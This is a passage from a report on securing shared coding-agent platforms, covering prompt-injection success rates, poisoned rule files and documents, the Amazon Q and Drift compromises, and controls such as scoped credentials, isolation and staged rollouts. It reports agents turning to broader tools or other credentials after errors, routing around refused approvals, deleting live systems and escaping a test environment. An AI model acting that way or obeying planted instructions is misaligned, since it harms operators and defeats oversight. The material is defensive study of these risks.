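Several tests from October and November 2026 help show whether 5% is realistic. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared ordinary planted instructions with ones that closely resembled the user's task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents that use a web browser. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, used a group of AI agents as a persistent attacker.

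| Test | Success with text written in advance | Success when the attacker keeps revising the text |
|---|---|---|
| *On Task, Off Track*: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and four other recent models | About 0–2% for ordinary instructions, 3–17% for ones close to the task | Not tested |
| *BrowseSafe++*: seven models | 0.5–4% | 31–95% within 64 attempts |
| Kurakin and colleagues: Gemini 4 Argon | Under 1% for recent Gemini models, using attacks that people wrote | 13% within 150 attempts, 34% within 320 |
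| Kurakin and colleagues: six other models | Not tested | 90–99% within 320 attempts |

A 5% success rate for text that an attacker writes once and leaves on a page is on the high side for crude attempts but plausible for text that resembles the agent's task. The Decoder reports similarly low figures from Anthropic. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

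The rates are much higher when the attacker can see what went wrong and try again. Someone attacking a company's internal agent usually can't see that, although they might practise on the same commercial model elsewhere. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models. The attacker's goal in their tests was an unrelated but harmless action, which a model may be less likely to resist than an obviously damaging one.

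Success also depended on how capable the attacking model was. Within 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13 of 100 scenarios. A company's agent could therefore become easier to attack as attackers get better models, even if the agent stays the same.

The setting can make an even larger difference. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) connected coding agents to robot arms and found that GPT-6 Astra and related models followed planted instructions in 82% to 91% of cases. A company's internal platform is also an unusual setting, and none of these tests used one. A low attack success rate on a public test is therefore weak evidence that the company's own agent is safe.

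Repeated exposure appears to add almost as much risk as it would if runs were independent. In *On Task, Off Track*, instructions close to the task worked on GPT-5.6 Sol 13.7% of the time on one attempt and 32.4% of the time within three attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 35.7%. This suggests that the risk in the shop's example is closer to 99.4% than to 5%, though three attempts are far fewer than 100 runs.

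Using several models might not help much. In *BrowseSafe++*, 28% of the tasks failed on all seven models, although the attacker tailored its text to each model. The cheapest model on a platform may also be the most vulnerable. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks on five models, four never complied, but one small, fast model complied in 19% of cases. A company might well use such a model to sort bug reports, which contain much of the text that comes from outside.

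### Rule files and shared documents

Planted text works only if the agent mistakes it for an instruction, but a tampered rule file can work without that mistake because the platform tells its agents to follow the rules. Good results on tests of planted text are therefore weak evidence that agents are safe from tampered rule files. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier research in which tampered rule files took over AI coding editors in up to 84% of attempts.

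The damage depends on how many agents read the file. At Stripe, one altered rule could affect three different agent products, but usually only while they work in that rule's folder.

An attacker might use flawed documentation instead of planting an instruction. Jha and colleagues give the example of documentation with a plausible but flawed method for checking login tokens. An agent that relies on it could copy the flaw throughout a codebase. Narrow credentials would not prevent this, because it would be a repeated fault, though a deliberately caused one.

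Many companies keep a searchable index of internal documents for their agents, and anyone who can write to it can influence what other teams' agents read. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. In one experiment that Jha and colleagues cite, five planted texts per question were enough to control the answers almost every time, even in a collection of millions of texts. That experiment used general questions, so the success rate for code may differ.

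### Tools, packages and the Amazon Q extension

An agent reads the descriptions of its tools and the results they return, so a compromised tool server can mislead every agent that uses it. For example, the server could report that an operation succeeded while hiding the damage it did. The company may have checked the tool only when it was first connected. At Stripe, a new tool becomes available to hundreds of agents immediately, so a harmful one could reach them just as quickly.

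Attackers can also get in through software packages, because models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist and an attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name. Jha and colleagues cite research that found invented names in at least 5.2% of recommendations from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source ones. Those models are now old, and the rates may have fallen. Many of the names recurred, so a shared agent could add the same harmful package to several services.

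In July 2025, an attacker tampered with a coding agent itself, Amazon's Q Developer extension for the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the extension's build settings had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public codebase, and the next release included that code automatically.

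TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the change to 13 July and the release to 17 July, and reports nearly one million installs of the extension. The number of people who received the altered version isn't public. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code called Amazon's AI tool with a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. If the attack had worked, the tool would have been a confused deputy acting with each developer's access.

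AWS found that the code had changed no customer's systems because a syntax error had stopped it from running. AWS replaced the token and released a clean version.

The case shows that one overly broad token and an automatic release can put an attacker's prompt inside a coding agent that many people use. The token let the attacker reach far beyond the codebase it could change, much like the login agent's permission to edit the shop's deployment settings. An internal platform that updates its agents automatically could have the same weakness. The case doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed the prompt, or how many services at one company would have been harmed.

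### Stolen credentials and the Drift breach

An attacker who steals a platform's credentials doesn't have to fool an agent. The theft from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for company websites, shows how far such an attack can spread. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. For each connection, Drift held an access token, a credential that let it use Salesforce on the company's behalf.

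Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code between March and June 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment, took customers' tokens and used them to collect data. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the AWS environment.

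Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thefts from Salesforce lasted from at least 8 to 18 August. They found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. On 28 August, after finding that the attacker had also accessed a very small number of email accounts, Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

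Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the attacker logged in with a stolen credential on 12 August and copied the text of its customer support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn of the breach until 23 August.

Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker searched the stolen data for credentials like these, including AWS keys. One stolen set of credentials could therefore have led to others at companies that had never used Drift.

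The breach also shows a limit of separate credentials. Drift's customers had separate tokens, but Drift kept them where a single intruder could get them all. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Google analyst Tyler McLellan as saying that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. If the clothing shop created 40 narrow credentials but kept them all in one place that its agent platform could open, an intruder who took over the platform could still reach all 40 services. The credentials would protect the shop only against a misled agent that received them one at a time.

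The Drift theft is only partly comparable to an attack on internal coding agents. Drift was an outside company's product, the victims were separate companies, and the attacker took data without stopping any services. The attacker also used the tokens directly, so an ordinary program that stored them the same way would have been just as exposed. A similar theft from a coding platform could do more damage if the stolen credentials also allowed changes to code or live systems.

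## Which access controls limit the damage?

The attacker who broke into Drift could take many companies' tokens because Drift stored them together, and the tokens worked until someone revoked them. A company can make such a theft from its own agent platform less useful by giving each task a short-lived credential with narrow permissions. The company must first be able to tell its agents apart.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

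Microsoft (2026) recommends that each agent have its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of sharing a secret with other agents. Logs then show which agent acted, and engineers can block one agent without stopping the rest. But a separate identity doesn't limit what an agent can do if its role still grants broad permissions.

The main drawback is that someone has to review each agent identity's permissions and retire the identity when nobody needs the agent any more. Microsoft advises companies to keep the identity stable and put the time limit on its permissions, so they don't have to create a new identity for every task.

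OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how to tie a credential to one task. When an engineer starts a task, the platform creates a token that records who asked and what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works on one system, for one kind of action, for a short time.

Suppose the shop's 5,000 weekly runs are spread evenly over the week and across its 40 services, and each run gets a credential for one service that lasts an hour. About 30 credentials are valid at any moment, and an intruder who copies them all can change about 21 services. If the credentials last ten minutes instead, about five are valid at any moment, and the intruder can change four or five services.

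Credential expiry helps less if the intruder stays inside the platform that issues the credentials and keeps collecting new ones. It also does little against a fast theft, such as the copying of Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes. Tasks that outlast their credentials need a way to renew them, and OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not cancel credentials the agent already has. Neither company's guidance includes data on how much damage these controls prevent.

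### Small tool sets

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Stripe gives its Minions a small set of tools by default, partly because agents perform better with fewer choices. Engineers can add groups of tools for particular kinds of work. But an agent may get stuck without the right tool, which tempts engineers to add more groups than they need.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that restricting which tools an agent can use is only the first level of least privilege. If the shop gives an agent a tool that edits settings, the platform should also check whether the current step needs the tool and which service's settings the agent is trying to edit. It should also limit how much data the tool returns. If the agent hands part of the job to a helper agent, the helper should get only the permissions for that part.

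Tools also change after a company approves them. A tool that only reads tickets today might gain the ability to edit them in its next update, so OpenAI recommends blocking any new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

### Stripe's disposable machines

Stripe built its devboxes for human engineers, well before it had coding agents. They are standardised and easy to replace, and an engineer might have half a dozen running at a time.

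The devboxes run in Stripe's test environment. According to Stripe, Minions have no access to real user data or production services, and they can't connect to arbitrary addresses on the internet, so Stripe can let an agent run any command without asking for permission. That freedom is dangerous on an engineer's laptop, which often holds personal credentials and can connect to production. On a devbox, an agent that deletes every file destroys only one replaceable machine. Planted text also can't get the agent to send customer records to an attacker, because the agent has no access to them.

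A devbox can't contain all the damage an agent could do, because many of the tools in Toolshed act on other systems. Stripe therefore has a second control, a security framework that stops Minions from using their tools for destructive actions. Stripe doesn't explain how the framework identifies these actions. This is often hard, because the same command may delete an unused test database or one that another team depends on.

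*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for isolation. The system gives each agent a private copy of the codebase inside a restricted environment and asks for approval when the agent tries to copy its changes back. Zhao ran 80 attacks, such as attempts to read stored credentials or send secrets out. All of them succeeded against an unprotected setup and none against Aegis OS. When Zhao switched off any one protection, the attacks it was meant to stop worked again. But Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, so the results don't show how well the system would resist an outsider who had studied it.

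Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but "high-maintenance", because engineers have to configure each new capability. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026.

Stripe's blueprints also surround the agent with fixed program steps, so a check always runs even if the agent would have skipped it. Stripe says these steps make the system more reliable but gives no figures. Engineers must write and maintain them, and a mistake in one could affect every run that uses it.

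### What leaves the box

The devbox no longer offers protection once an agent's code is merged and deployed, because the code then runs with the service's own credentials and real customer data. The clothing shop's retry code could still have charged customers twice even if it had been written on a perfectly isolated machine. Stripe relies on tests and human review to catch such faults.

An attacker can also plant text that leads the agent to write a security flaw into its pull request. OpenAI recommends letting a coding agent propose a fix but not merge it, and having the codebase reject unapproved packages or changes that disable security tests. Aegis OS requires separate approval for changes to build scripts and CI settings, even if the engineer has already approved the agent's other changes for the next hour. This extra approval is sensible because CI may hold credentials.

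### Meta's Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

With all three, an attacker can get text to the agent, direct it to something valuable and have it act on the attacker's behalf. Removing any one of the three prevents this sequence. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

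One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems. Since it has the second and third properties, it must not read untrusted text. Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it. At the clothing shop, an agent with production access could then no longer read customers' bug reports. Someone could rewrite each report first. The shop could also use another agent with no production access to investigate, but that agent's findings might include the attacker's text.

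The rule targets prompt injection, and Meta says it doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent like Kiro could follow the rule and still delete a live system, because it can make a bad decision without reading an attacker's text.

Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably resist prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison quotes results from a test Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode. If the attempts were independent, that would suggest a success rate below about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and attackers have succeeded against other models by repeatedly revising their text. It therefore seems too early to drop the rule.

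### When nobody knows what the task will need

Regulators in Singapore and China both recommend least privilege for agents, and hardly anyone disputes the principle. It is difficult to apply because an agent's needs often become clear only once it is working. If an engineer asks why checkout is slow, the agent may only have to read a log, or it may have to change the database settings. Granting every permission the agent could need recreates the broad role, but if the platform grants too few, the agent stops or keeps asking for more.

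One approach is to predict which permissions an agent needs from its task description. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. The test weighted the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the safest. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted the permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%.

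These percentages also count permissions that the system should have granted, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan's small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, did so in 11% at comparable settings. However, it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for Noyan's model. Before the test, Noyan had decided that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and be at least 90% precise in what it granted. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings.

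The other approach is to start an agent with few permissions and add more as it works. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a detailed version in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Each agent always holds a small set of baseline permissions. It can request more, up to a limit set by its owner, but each addition expires. Extra permissions also use up a budget for as long as the agent holds them. Their design forbids some combinations, including all three properties in Meta's rule, regardless of the budget.

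The cost of the extra permissions is:

**cost per minute = closeness multiplier × sum of (power × repeat factor) over all extra permissions**

In the proposal's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The repeat factor starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The closeness multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of Meta's three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third. A property stays with the session after its permission expires, because the agent may retain private data that it can no longer open.

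Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public codebase. It reads the code for six minutes, at 1.5 units a minute. Then it requests write permission, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and gives up both permissions six minutes later when the fix is done. The total is 93 units. If it had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240.

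In a second example, an agent reads planted instructions to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private codebase a minute, and its usage climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets into eight codebases but doesn't have enough units for a ninth. The system blocks every attempt to publish, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

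These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the model's behaviour visible, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against treating them as an empirical result. Even in the simulation, the budget let the agent read eight private codebases. If the leases had allowed it to delete services instead, eight deletions would have caused a serious outage. The proposal therefore recommends forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

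An attacker could also block the agent's legitimate work by wasting the budget. The guarantees hold only if the system issues every credential the agent can use, so a forgotten password on the agent's machine would defeat them. Some of the necessary technology already exists, such as GitHub tokens that last an hour and give access only to named codebases.

### Do agents choose less power when they can see it?

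The proposal assumes that an agent will prefer weaker permissions if it can see how much access each one gives. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a separate experiment on eight models and 544 tasks. The agent could complete each task with any of six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. To change an employee's manager, for example, it could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed.

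The researchers added a label to each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs they also told the model to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level before using anything stronger. Nothing forced the model to comply. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Finished without a powerful tool |
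|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved the first figure but barely changed the second. The model usually tried each ordinary tool once and then turned to a powerful one. The instruction worked better, probably because it told the model to retry. Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

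Caution also left tasks unfinished. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of tasks, but it completed just 20% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

The researchers also tested the smaller models without tool errors and found that errors caused most of their overreach. Qwen3-30B used a powerful tool in 6% of tasks when every tool worked and in 88% when the ordinary ones failed at first. The agent at PocketOS also looked for another credential after it ran into a problem. If a tool server on a shared platform went down for a few minutes, hundreds of agents might get errors and turn to broader tools at the same time.

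The experiment covers only the visible costs, so nobody has yet shown how well leases and budgets work in practice. The models it tested are also older than the best ones of late 2026. In about half of the tasks, even the best combination either didn't finish or used a powerful tool to finish, so a company should remove tools that an agent doesn't need instead of relying on it to choose well.

### Can people approve the risky steps?

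Many coding agents ask the engineer who started them to approve individual actions. In 50 scripted runs of 30 steps each, Zhao found that between 45% and 57% of the agent's tool calls would have triggered an approval prompt, depending on the settings. In logs from 52 real sessions, a list of pre-approved commands brought the rate down to 29%, which is still about 154 prompts per session.

Zhao warns that frequent approval prompts train people to approve commands without looking, but the study had no human participants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts. That figure is also weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

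A better test of human approval is whether people block dangerous commands. The technology blog Hyrax reports that testers in an Anthropic study blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall over time. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, so it has an interest in the comparison. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

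Suppose an agent starts deleting the settings of the shop's 40 services one by one, and a person has a 13.6% chance of blocking each command. On average, about six deletions get through before the first block. The number is probably higher in practice, because someone who has approved five similar commands is likely to approve the sixth. If one command can delete everything, as at PocketOS, the person has only one chance to block it.

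Engineers who carefully review an agent's code still seem to approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents than among those who didn't (70% versus 43%), so warnings alone may not help much. The developers reported their own habits and weren't a representative sample.

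Approval prompts often give users little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user approval played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

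In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make the prompts stop. The paper's alternative limits each such approval to a specific boundary, so one click no longer gives the agent unrestricted use of a tool. Refusing a request may not stop an agent either, because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

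A platform can require a second person's approval for destructive actions, such as deleting a live database. It holds the action until someone who didn't start the task agrees to it. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage. Microsoft recommends extra approval for deletions, data exports and changes to permissions. The main drawback is delay, which matters most when an agent is trying to fix an outage.

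Requiring approval works only if requests for it are rare. Isolation makes them rarer, because an agent that can't damage anything outside its sandbox doesn't need approval for each step inside it. Aegis OS would have reduced the prompts in Zhao's real sessions from about 154 to six per session by asking mainly when changes left the private copy. The reviewer also needs to see what the action will change. The platform should supply that description, because an agent that has followed planted text may describe its request misleadingly.

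No study here measured how often a second person stops an agent's destructive action, and the 13.6% figure is a reason not to expect too much from human review. An automated check could screen requests first, but like an AI code reviewer, it might miss the same kind of destructive request every time. For actions an agent should never take, a firm block is safer than human review or an automated check.

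### Controls and types of failure

Access controls mainly limit how many services a spreading fault or an attack can reach. They do little about repeated faults, such as the double charges, because each faulty copy needs only its own service's permissions.

| Control | Repeated fault | Spreading fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | Help engineers trace which agent wrote the code | Let engineers shut out one agent, but don't reduce its reach | The same |
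| Short-lived credentials for one task and service | No effect | Strong limit on direct damage | Strong limit, unless the attacker stays inside the platform |
| Small tool sets | Almost no effect | Remove some destructive actions | Remove some of the attacker's options |
| Isolated environment | No effect once the code is merged | Strong limit until the code is merged | Strong limit, except for flaws planted in the code |
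| Fixed program steps | Help only if a step checks for that fault, and a bad step can add one | Stop the agent from skipping checks | Modest help |
| Rule of Two | No effect | No effect on the agent's own mistakes | Blocks the worst outcomes of prompt injection |
| Leases, budgets and forbidden combinations | No effect | Should limit reach, but untested | Should limit reach, but untested |
| Second person's approval for destructive actions | No effect, because the reviewer sees actions and not code | Useful if requests are rare and clear | Useful if the platform describes the action |

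## How can a shared fault be caught and undone early?

Access controls could not have prevented the clothing shop's double charges. To limit the damage, the shop would have needed to notice the faulty retry code while only a few services had it, undo it quickly, and find the other copies.

### A few services first

A staged rollout limits how many services a faulty change reaches before anyone notices. Suppose an agent makes the same change in 100 services, and the change contains a fault that shows itself with 30% probability in each service-hour. The company first deploys the change to two services and waits four hours, which gives eight service-hours. The chance that the fault stays hidden is:

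**0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058, or about 6%**

Suppose also that every service with the fault fails, and that loss grows with the square of the number of failed services. Releasing the change everywhere at once then causes a loss of 10,000 units. The first stage reduces the expected loss to about 580 units, nearly all of it from the 6% of cases in which the fault gets through. A second stage of ten more services for two hours would reduce the expected loss to about 12.5 units.

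These figures depend heavily on how likely the fault is to become visible in each service-hour. If that chance were 3%, the fault would stay hidden through the first stage 78% of the time, and the company would have to wait almost two days to reduce that to 6%.

AWS (2021) describes a typical release at the company, as of 2020. Each stage, or "wave", covers more of the world than the last:

| Stage | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
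|---|---|---|
| Start of every wave | One machine or similar unit, serving at most 10% of local requests | 1 hour |
| First wave | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| Second wave | One busy region | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | Three regions, then up to 12, then the rest | 2 to 4 hours each |

The whole release takes four or five working days. The wait can also include a minimum number of requests, such as 100, because few faults show up during a night with little activity.

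A company with an agent platform needs to stage changes across regions, as AWS does for each service, and across services, as in the 100-service example. It can stage a change across services only if it knows that the edits to those services are all part of the same change. Spotify's Java migration would meet that condition, but the shop's retry code would not, because four teams each asked for their own. Each copy would have had its own rollout, and nobody would have had a reason to hold one back because of another.

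### Rollback and cells

AWS's system automatically reinstalls the previous version if an alarm goes off during a release or the waiting period after it. Because a change to one service can break another, the system responds to an alarm in any of a team's services by rolling back all of that team's releases in progress in the region.

Rollback gets harder when agents produce many changes. If a fault surfaces after dozens of later changes, returning to the old version removes those too, including any security patches. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), a Google paper on using AI to keep services running, recommends switching off the faulty part with a feature flag or having AI write a targeted fix. A fix from the agent that made the mistake needs its own staged rollout. Rolling back the code also doesn't refund the customers whom the shop charged twice.

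Slow releases are also risky because they leave different parts of a system on different versions. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a payments outage at Google in March 2022. Engineers had removed every use of a database field from the code before deleting the field. But one part of the system had a slow release schedule, so its live version still depended on the field.

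A company can also divide a service into cells, complete copies that run separately and each serve some of the customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares them to the watertight compartments of a ship. With ten cells, a bad update to one leaves about 90% of requests unaffected, according to AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of failure*. Engineers also have fewer machines to examine when something breaks.

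Cells work well with staged rollouts because a change can be tested in the first cell before it reaches the rest. But once every cell runs the same faulty version, one trigger can stop them all. Walcer and colleagues describe a similar case in Google's network, which used a single model of a device throughout. In March 2020, a shift in traffic set off an undiscovered bug in that model and caused a large regional outage. Cells would also give little protection against an agent whose role allowed it to change all of them. They add work too. AWS's *Cell deployment* warns that a company may have to deploy and operate hundreds of copies instead of one.

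### CrowdStrike's release to everyone at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Nothing suggests a coding agent was involved, but the update is the best-known example of what happens without a staged rollout.

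CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to one part of the software expecting 21 pieces of information when another part supplied only 20. The mismatch arrived with a new version in February but did no harm for months, because the tests and the first few updates let the 21st item match anything, so the software never had to read it. An update on 19 July required the 21st item, so the software tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

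Before the July update, CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, starting with its own computers. The July update was configuration data, which went through a separate channel without stages. A small first stage would very probably have caught the fault, since machines crashed soon after receiving the update. CrowdStrike has since added stages to that channel, with a wait after each, and lets customers choose when and where they receive such updates. About 99% of the affected software was back online after ten days.

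### Faults that pass every stage

A fault that occurs only at month-end will not appear on an ordinary day, even if more services run the change or engineers watch them for longer that afternoon. The change passes every stage, and all 100 services fail together on the last day of the month. A release that takes five working days includes a month-end at most about a quarter of the time, and by then the change may already have reached most services. The shop's retry code was similar, because it worked until the bank responded slowly.

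Google Cloud had an outage like this in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so no stage of the rollout tested it, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. When such a change came, it reached every region within seconds (Google incident report, quoted in Willison, 2025), and the code crashed around the world.

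At both Google and CrowdStrike, the code went out in stages, but the data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. Staging the data would probably have contained both failures. Google also says it would have caught the problem by putting the code behind a feature flag and turning it on gradually.

Some faults appear only under certain conditions, such as month-end or a slow bank. A company can test for them in advance by setting the clock to month-end, replaying records from the last month-end, or simulating a slow bank. But somebody has to think of the condition first, and an agent that overlooked it when writing the code may also overlook it when writing the tests. Google therefore keeps the agent that writes code separate from the one that writes the tests or reviews the result. This may help less if both agents run on the same model.

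### The agent's own updates

A new model version, rule file or tool needs a staged rollout as much as a code change does, because it can affect every change that agents make from then on, in any service. A platform team could easily treat it as an internal matter, since it changes no service on the day it arrives. AWS already releases configuration, feature flags and engineers' tools in stages, as it does code. An agent platform could likewise give a new model the tasks for a few services and compare its results with the old model's before giving it more.

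Tests before release catch some faults but not all. Google runs its incident-response agents every night against recent real incidents before it approves new versions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

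A small decline in quality takes much longer to detect than a crash. Suppose engineers normally reverse 2% of the agent's changes, and a new model doubles that to 4%. In a stage of 100 changes, the company would expect four reversals instead of two, but the old model would also produce four or more about one time in seven. With 1,000 changes, the company would expect 40 instead of 20, and the old model would rarely produce that many. At Stripe's February rate of 1,300 pull requests a week, a stage that received a tenth of the work would need almost eight weeks to reach 1,000.

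Restoring the old model or rule file also doesn't remove code that agents wrote with the new one. Engineers have to find that code separately.

### Labels and the search for copies

To make that search possible, the platform can label every change with the agent, model version, rule files and tools behind it. The labels also make faults easier to notice. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is 1%, so the problem is barely visible on a graph of the whole service but obvious on one that separates the versions.

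The same reasoning applies to an agent's changes. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 changes in a month, and 2% are normally faulty. Twenty of the changes follow a new rule file, and four of those are faulty. The month's total rises from about 20 faults to about 24, which looks ordinary. But at the normal 2% rate, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of 20 changes would contain four or more faulty ones. A company that compares hundreds of labels every month will still occasionally see such a pattern by chance, so a suspicious label is a reason to read the code before blaming the rule file.

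Someone also has to compare failures across teams. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, customer support and forums to find outages that ordinary monitoring has missed. A company could group its internal bug reports similarly. Grouping them by symptom would miss some reports that share a cause, because in the contest study by Nogueira and colleagues, one shared mistake produced 16 different patterns of failure.

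When engineers find one faulty service, a text search will find only near-identical copies. The labels give them a wider list of everything the same model wrote under the same rules. Testing for the faulty behaviour is probably more reliable than either. After its outage, CrowdStrike changed its build software to count the inputs of every component like the faulty one, and confirmed that no others had the mismatch. The shop could simulate a slow bank and test all 40 services against it. This test would catch the gift card service even if its code looked nothing like checkout's.

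The search helps most when the copies would fail at different times. If one slow Friday makes all four fail, customers will notice the failures before the search finds the copies.

### Rate limits, logs and a way to stop everything

An agent can turn one mistake into several. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may make a wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. For example, an agent might delete a setting, see an error and try to fix it by changing neighbouring services.

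If the platform let agents change only one live service every ten minutes, even the shop's alarm, which runs five minutes behind, would go off before an agent could delete a second service's settings. The limit would have to apply to all runs combined, since 40 runs with separate limits could still damage 40 services at once.

An urgent fix for all 40 services would take six and a half hours under the same limit, so people need a way to raise it. AWS similarly lets a team shorten its waits between stages in an emergency, but only after some of the company's most experienced engineers have examined the change.

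If the agent does complete several deletions, engineers need to know exactly which ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want a complete record of each agent's actions that nobody can alter. This record matters even more after an emergency stop, which may leave some tasks half finished.

Google has built such a stop, called the "Red Button", for the agents that respond to its outages. It lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. A coding platform needs the same control, but stopping its agents doesn't remove the code they have already merged.

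Companies also need to practise using these controls. During a YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried a risky procedure for reducing load, and it caused further failures. Walcer and colleagues recommend testing such procedures before an emergency. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that engineers at the chat company put off using unfamiliar rollback tools because they feared making things worse. They became comfortable with the tools only through training and frequent use.

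Even a good stop button may not end an outage quickly. The code behind Google's June 2025 outage had one, and engineers found the cause within ten minutes and released a fix after 40 minutes. The effects still lasted about seven hours, partly because so many systems restarted at once that they overloaded the infrastructure they depended on.

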